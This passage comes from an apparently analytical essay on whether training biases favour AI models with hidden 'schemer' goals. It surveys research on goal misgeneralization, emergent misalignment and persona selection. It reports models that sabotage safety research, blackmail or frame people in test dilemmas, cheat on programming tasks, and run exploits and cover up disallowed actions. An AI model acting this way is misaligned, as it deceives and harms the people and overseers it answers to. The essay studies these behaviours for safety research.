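where $K(g)$ is the description length of the goal in bits and $b$ is the strength of the bias. A goal that is $\Delta K$ bits shorter than its rival is then $2^{b\Delta K}$ times as likely. The table uses Carlsmith's estimate of 50 bits and the two sizes that Hubinger mentioned, 10 and 10,000 bits.

| Strength $b$ | 10 bits shorter | 50 bits shorter | 10,000 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
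| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.4 | $10^{30}$ |
| 0.1 | 2 | 32 | $10^{301}$ |
| 1 | 1,024 | $10^{15}$ | $10^{3010}$ |

The 50 bits are the same tiny share of the model's parameters in every row. If simplicity is an extra criterion, that saving can still be decisive or negligible, depending on $b$.

The best evidence for a large $b$ comes from the Boolean functions of seven inputs. Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$ in networks with moderate random weights, which corresponds to $b = 1$, and they could not make the bias significantly stronger than this. The factor of $10^{25}$ they found with much larger weights corresponds to a $b$ of very roughly 0.65, since $b = 1$ would give a factor closer to $10^{38}$.

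In another test, they discarded every function above a set complexity limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it hardly affected the errors of the strongly biased networks, because they rarely learned the more complex functions. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit made more errors as the limit rose. So a strength near 1 is realistic for small networks when $K$ measures how well the list of a network's outputs compresses, but it may not be for the goals of a large model.

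The value of $b$ is also meaningless unless $K$ is defined independently of the training procedure, because, as Sterkenburg points out, every predictor has a simplicity bias by some measure of description length. If $K(g)$ were defined as $\log_2 (1/P(g))$, where $P(g)$ is the probability that training produces $g$, then $b$ would equal 1 for any training procedure.

Even an independent $K$ depends on the programming language. Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, which is more than the 50 at stake here, so switching languages could make the intended goal shorter than the schemer's. A defender of the argument has to say which language matches the way neural networks store goals.

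*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) contrasts description length with another measure of simplicity, the learning coefficient. In ordinary statistical models, the coefficient is half the number of parameters, so it can serve as an effective parameter count. By the volume formula for random weights, each parameter that needs a precise value multiplies the volume of good fits by about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss. At $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the volume shrinks by a factor of about 1,000 per parameter, or about ten bits.

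If a schemer needed 50 fewer precise parameters, it would occupy about $10^{150}$ times as much volume, other things being equal. That advantage is far larger than the one at $b = 1$, but it applies only to a learner that finds solutions in proportion to their volume. Converting parameters into bits one for one, as Carlsmith's estimate does, is therefore a substantial assumption.

A stronger bias does not always favour schemers. Take the earlier example in which the intended goal needs 60 bits and there are $2^{50}$ schemer goals of 80 bits each. Under the formula, the odds in favour of the schemers as a group are

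$$2^{50-20b}.$$

The odds of a schemer goal over the intended one are about $10^{15}$ to 1 with no bias, a billion to 1 at $b = 1$, and even at $b = 2.5$. Each schemer goal is longer than the intended one, so schemer goals can be more likely overall only because there are many of them, and a stronger bias reduces that advantage. Evidence for a strong bias therefore supports the argument that training selects the single simplest goal, but it can weaken the argument that training produces schemers because there are so many schemer goals.

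At $b = 0$, the formula assigns equal probability to all goals that fit, as the strict counting argument does. But training with no bias towards simplicity could still have other biases.

### Two cues that coincide in training

The agent in CoinRun learned to go right because the coin was always on the right. A linear network with two inputs can reproduce the ambiguity between following the coin and heading for the end of the level. Suppose the first input gives the direction of the coin with strength 1, and the second gives the direction of the end of the level with strength 2. Positive inputs and outputs mean right. In training, both inputs always point right, so the only example is the input (1, 2) with the target output 1.

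Yun and colleagues used this example to compare three kinds of two-layer linear network. The networks started with the same coefficients but reached different solutions. The table gives the solutions that training approaches as the starting weights shrink to zero, and what each does in two new situations.

| Network | Coefficients | Share of the training output due to coin and end of level | Coin left, end right | Coin right, end out of view |
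|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.2, 0.4 | 20%, 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Diagonal | 0, 0.5 | 0%, 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Convolutional | 0.33, 0.33 | 33%, 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

All three networks can represent the same functions and fit the training example perfectly. When the cues conflict, they all go right, away from the coin. When only the coin is in view, the diagonal network does not respond to it, while the other two still move towards it.

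The architecture matters more here than the depth. In the limit of small starting weights, the fully connected network splits its reliance 20 to 80 between the two cues at every depth, while the diagonal network, if its weights start equal, relies only on the stronger cue at every depth of two or more.

The diagonal network learns to follow the end of the level because that signal is twice as large as the coin's, not because the rule is simpler. Following only the coin and following only the end of the level each take one input and one coefficient. If the coin's signal had strength 4 instead, the network would learn to follow the coin, even though neither rule would be any shorter than before. Both rules also have rank 1, since the network has only one output.

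These networks have no goals, and their coefficients measure only how much the output depends on each cue. But the example shows that knowing a network is deep and was trained by gradient descent isn't enough to predict which of two coinciding cues will control its behaviour.

### From low rank to simple goals

Even if large networks favour low rank, we can conclude that they favour simple goals only if we specify which matrix has low rank and how it encodes the goal.

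In Greenblatt's sketch, a goal is a weighted sum of the model's predictions about the world. The weights form a single row, which has rank one whatever their values. A preference for low rank therefore doesn't favour a goal that is only about paperclips, with one nonzero weight, over a goal that mixes 10,000 unrelated concerns, with 10,000 nonzero weights.

A similar difficulty arises if the goal is a pointer to a concept that the model already has. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese aesthetic appreciation of imperfect, impermanent things. A model may need more parameters to represent wabi-sabi than pleasure, but once it has both concepts, he sees no obvious reason why pursuing one should take more parameters than pursuing the other. If each concept is a direction in the space of the network's features, either pointer is a single direction and adds at most one to the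 rank.

Carlsmith considers one possible answer, that a model might store its concepts in something like a database, with simpler concepts at shorter addresses. If pleasure is at location 15 and wabi-sabi is at location 125,355, their addresses take 4 and 17 bits to write down. Schemers could then have an advantage, because they can use whichever suitable goal has the shortest address. He notes that this relies on a specific picture of how a model stores and looks up concepts. The 13-bit difference is also a difference in description length, so a theorem about rank would not apply to it.

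The low rank may be a property of the whole network, in which case the rank is the number of independent features the network uses. A schemer has to perform as well as an aligned model, so it needs every feature that the task requires, and a goal unrelated to the task might need one more. A preference for low rank would therefore, if anything, favour goals, such as the intended one, that are built from features the task already uses.

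A simple rule can have a high rank. For example, a system that gives each of 100 users the action they request computes the 100-by-100 identity matrix, which has full rank even though it can be described in one line.

Matrix completion also differs from the scheming case in its data. Depth changed the final matrix because training examples had some of their outputs missing. An aligned model and a schemer give the same outputs in training and differ in situations that training never contained, such as a real opportunity to escape. Such a situation corresponds to a matrix column with no known entries. A linear network that starts near zero fills that column with values near zero, whatever its depth, so the low-rank effect of depth does not appear. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because it scores only the action that a model takes. It therefore also leaves gaps in situations the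 model has encountered, and depth might affect how a network fills those.

### A bias that linear networks may miss

Defenders of the argument can reply that studying linear networks misses the relevant bias, because nonlinear functions create it. The experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) support this reply well. The researchers generated data with two features that each predicted the label, a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually less reliable. They then made the shortcut easier to extract, for instance by giving it a much larger signal, and measured how much more a network relied on it than a statistically optimal classifier would.

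Linear models showed relatively little bias, but one hidden layer with ReLU or tanh was enough to produce a clear one. In an experiment where the shortcut was right 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as large as the other feature's, the bias of ReLU networks grew with depth. Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks, using approximations, and found the bias with ReLU but not in linear networks. ResNet-18, an image classifier, showed a similar bias when the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. It relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable guide.

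This is consistent with the coin example, in which a linear network did rely mostly on the stronger cue, because the single training example there did not determine how to balance the cues. Hermann and colleagues trained on 3,200 noisy examples, which largely determine the best balance, and a linear model can compensate for a weak signal with a larger coefficient. Their nonlinear networks departed from that balance even though the data contained evidence for it. A bias of this kind could matter even when the rival solutions do not perform exactly alike.

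However, the experiments measure a preference for features that are easy to extract, which don't necessarily have short descriptions. Making a signal 64 times as large does not shorten the rule that uses it. If the preference extends to goals, it should favour whatever is prominent during training, such as the reward, the intended goal or a rough proxy for the task. It gives no reason to expect a goal unrelated to the task, like maximizing hydrogen.

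The better evidence for a preference for short descriptions comes from Mingard and colleagues. But in their tanh networks for images, extra layers weakened the bias towards simple functions.

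## What has been measured about the goals models learn

Rank, weight norms and the compressibility of outputs are only indirect evidence about goals. A more direct method is to train a system on tasks where several goals would lead to the same actions, then test it where they would lead to different ones. Researchers have done this with game-playing agents and language models, and found that the systems clearly favoured some goals over others. A system may favour a goal because the goal has a short description, as in the simplicity argument, or because the training data contained many examples of it. In the second case, developers can change which goal the system learns by changing the data.

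### Goal misgeneralization in games

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the CoinRun agent, which learned to go right because the coin was always at the right end of the level in training. The coin was its only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin by. It missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have, so the coin had some effect on its behaviour. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often.

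Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn a proxy because it uses simpler features, because the network's biases favour those features, or because it gives more frequent feedback. They did not measure which of these explained the result. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem. "Go to the yellow thing" is no shorter than "go to the line", so the length of the rule does not explain the choice well. These agents were not pretrained on text, so their preferences cannot come from ideas that are familiar from text. Colour may have been easier for the network to pick out than shape.

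### Narrow and general misalignment

Language models provide a closer test. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security flaws, and found that in unrelated conversations the models then said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has a similar effect. A model could fit the medical data by giving bad advice only about medicine, or by becoming harmful in general.

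In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why models learn the general solution. After they trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

The narrow solution was surprisingly hard to produce. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not work, because the model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 removed the general misalignment, but then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The researchers therefore added a penalty:

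$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for answers in other fields have moved from those of the original chat model. With a large enough $\beta$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a smaller $\beta$, the model could also appear to be misaligned only on medical questions, but scaling up the fine-tuned weights revealed general misalignment that the penalty had only suppressed.

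Soligo and colleagues trained a narrow and a general solution in three forms, each acting on one layer of a 48-layer model. The smallest was a steering vector, a single vector added to the layer's activations. The other two were LoRA adapters of ranks 1 and 32, which add a product of two small matrices to a weight matrix.

They first compared efficiency, the ability to reach a low loss with small weights. They scaled each solution up and down and measured the training loss at every size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions.

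The second comparison was of stability. If $x$ is a trained steering vector or adapter matrix and $y$ is random noise perpendicular to it, the perturbed version is

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y .$$

As the noise level $\varepsilon$ rose, the loss of the narrow solutions increased faster in all three forms. When the researchers removed the penalty from models that had already learned the narrow solution and continued training, both the steering vectors and the adapters went back to general misalignment.

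These results are evidence of a preference for solutions with a small norm and stable performance. They do not show a preference for low rank, because the researchers chose the form of each adapter in advance. For example, a steering vector is one direction whether it produces narrow or general misalignment. The researchers also did not vary depth.

The general solution also fitted the training data better, so gradient descent could have selected it for its lower loss, without any implicit bias in the strict sense. In Carlsmith's terms, simplicity may have been a means to better performance here, not an extra criterion for choosing between solutions that perform equally well.

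One reply to the post suggests how this could happen. A narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical, and a few mistakes can raise its loss considerably. Suppose it gives the required bad answer a probability of 0.8 on 95% of the medical questions but only 0.001 on the other 5%. Its average loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability) is 0.56. A general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 has a lower loss, 0.51. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so it is not clear why they would make such mistakes. Soligo and colleagues had not yet tested the explanation.

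The result also depends on how one measures the size of a change. The general solution needs smaller weights, but it changes the model's probabilities about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions. If the simplest solution is defined as the one that alters the chat model's answers least, the narrow solution is simpler.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of simplicity from that of familiarity. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter instruction than "give harmful advice, but only about medicine", but text written by people probably also contains far more characters who are malicious in general than characters who are malicious only about medicine. The norms measure changes to a model that has already learned from such text, so adding a disposition can take only a small change because pretraining has already built most of it. Soligo and colleagues leave open why pretraining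 produces such an efficient representation of misalignment.

### Closeness to the training data

The general solution may not affect all prompts equally. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) predicted where misalignment would appear before doing any fine-tuning. They ran the original models on the fine-tuning data and on 822 prompts from real users, and measured how far each prompt's internal activations were from the average for the data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

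That figure probably overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt. It is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and it comes from the layer with the best correlation in each case, though many other layers showed the same trend. For the datasets of bad advice, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the data, so distance may partly reflect how open-ended a prompt is. For the insecure code, the researchers found no strong relationship between the two.

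They then changed the format of the data but kept the content. For example, medical advice about blood donation became a programming task whose code gave the same bad advice. The code versions produced less misalignment than the versions written as advice, with an average drop of 52.5%. If training simply found the shortest disposition consistent with the content, the two formats should have produced similar misalignment, because "be harmful" is equally short in both.

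They also extracted the direction in activation space that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model, Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. So there does not seem to be a single direction that every such dataset activates.

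This is evidence that closeness to the fine-tuning data matters, and closeness is one kind of familiarity. The study does not compare a short disposition with a long one that is equally close to the data, so it does not show whether simplicity has an effect of its own.

### The prior over motivations

In Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, from December 2025, a motivation gains influence during reinforcement learning if it leads to actions that training rewards. They define a "motivation" as a tendency to choose actions that the AI expects to bring about some result, so the model does not assume that the AI has a separate component that stores a goal.

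Reward-seekers, schemers and models with a mixture of narrower motives can all do equally well in training. A model with mixed motives might want to pass tests in programming tasks and to please the user in conversation. If all three behave identically in training, they get the same reward, so differences in reward can't determine which one training produces.

Mallen and Shlegeris group every influence other than selection by behaviour under the prior. If a mixture of habits starts out 1,000 times as likely as a schemer, and each round of training doubles the schemer's relative odds, the two are about equally likely after ten rounds. But if both earn the same reward, the mixture stays 1,000 times as likely.

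Mallen and Shlegeris list simplicity and the imitation of pretraining text as two separate parts of this prior. Simplicity could favour reward-seeking or scheming because one general motive might take fewer parameters than many specialized ones. Imitation could favour behaviour that is common in the text. They think pretraining still has a substantial influence, since many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting forms of cheating that would have been rewarded but that they never happened to try. They expect this influence to shrink as reinforcement learning grows. They do not measure how strong either simplicity or imitation is.

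A later clarification of the model warns against inferring motives from cheating alone, since an AI may cheat because it seeks reward, because it wants to look successful, or because cheating is one of many habits that training reinforced. The clarification also says the model has a large gap because it leaves out reflection. Once AI systems can think at length about what they want, that thinking might shape their motivations more than training does.

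### Characters learned in pretraining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give pretraining a much larger role. To predict text written by and about people, a language model has to learn how many different characters behave. On their account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. If the model learns to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, it becomes more like the sort of character who would do so. In its strictest form, the idea is Bayes' rule:

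$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{character})\; P(\text{character}\mid x).$$

The last factor is the prior, which comes from the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues think the strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence but captures much of what happens. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more likely.

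Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the idea, describes an experiment in which training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. This wider misalignment did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating. On this account, the wording mattered because someone who cheats on request need not be malicious.

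Another example involves making paperclips, the standard case of a simple goal in arguments about schemers. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal and let the model continue, and it named making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that later training rewarded this goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar stories about AI takeover. Because the goal is famous as well as short to describe, its appearance here is no evidence that training favours goals with short descriptions.

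An experiment by Tice and colleagues better separates familiarity from simplicity as explanations. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The extra text changes how often each kind of character appears in the training data, but not the length of a description of that character. The experiment shows that familiarity matters, although it does not rule out an additional effect of simplicity.

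Marks and colleagues combine the two ideas when they argue that personas provide "a simple way to fit the post-training data". They expect deep learning to reuse what it has already learned, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and report that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining, which supports this expectation.

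In this sense, a character is simple if it is easy to specify to a model that already contains it. If a character has a probability of one in a thousand under the pretrained model, an ideal code based on those probabilities needs about ten bits to pick it out, however complicated the character is. Preferring short codes of this kind is therefore the same as preferring characters that are already probable under the model. Carlsmith warns against this trivial kind of simplicity.

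Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that emergent misalignment is a change of persona. They found that harmfulness fell with distance from the fine-tuning data in fine-tuned models, but not in models prompted to act as an evil character. This counts against the view that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character on every prompt. It counts less strongly against a partial shift, in which the odds of different characters depend on the prompt.

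A model's preferences may not all belong to the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue an unfinished user message in which the user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. When heads led to the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, it favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, while the pretrained model behind it typically gave both outcomes about even odds. Training had therefore produced a preference that also affected what the model wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues also think that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that do not come from any character in the text.

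### How widely trained character generalizes

If training favoured the simplest disposition that fits the training data, examples of good behaviour in one kind of situation should often produce good behaviour everywhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turned down very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%.

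Transcripts that also contained good reasons for refusing brought the rate of harmful choices down to about 3%. The researchers got the same result from a much smaller and less similar dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them. It contained 3 million tokens (the units of text that models process), one twenty-eighth as many as the largest set of refusals. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit. The content of the answers made a large difference. The rate of harmful choices was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

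Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came mostly from gaps in safety training, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

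These experiments show that developers can shift a model's dispositions by changing what is familiar to it. They do not isolate the effect of familiarity, because the documents also explain principles and may make the intended character easier for the model to represent. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the methods work, and they ran most of their experiments on two classes of Claude models.

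Good behaviour does not always spread so far. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. A general preference for short dispositions would not predict this, since "behave well" is shorter than "behave well in situations like these". Nor would it predict that the effects of training on bad medical advice spread widely while those of training on refusals do not. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that, outside tests, Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. One reason Lindsey gives for interpretability research is the need to anticipate how training will shape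 alignment.

Familiarity may explain the uneven spread of good and bad behaviour. Malicious characters are common in fiction, but Marks and colleagues note that some traits developers want, such as comfort with being switched off, rarely appear there. To test this explanation, researchers would have to train models towards dispositions that are equally short to describe but differ in how often they occur in the pretraining text, and towards dispositions that are equally common but differ in the length of their descriptions.
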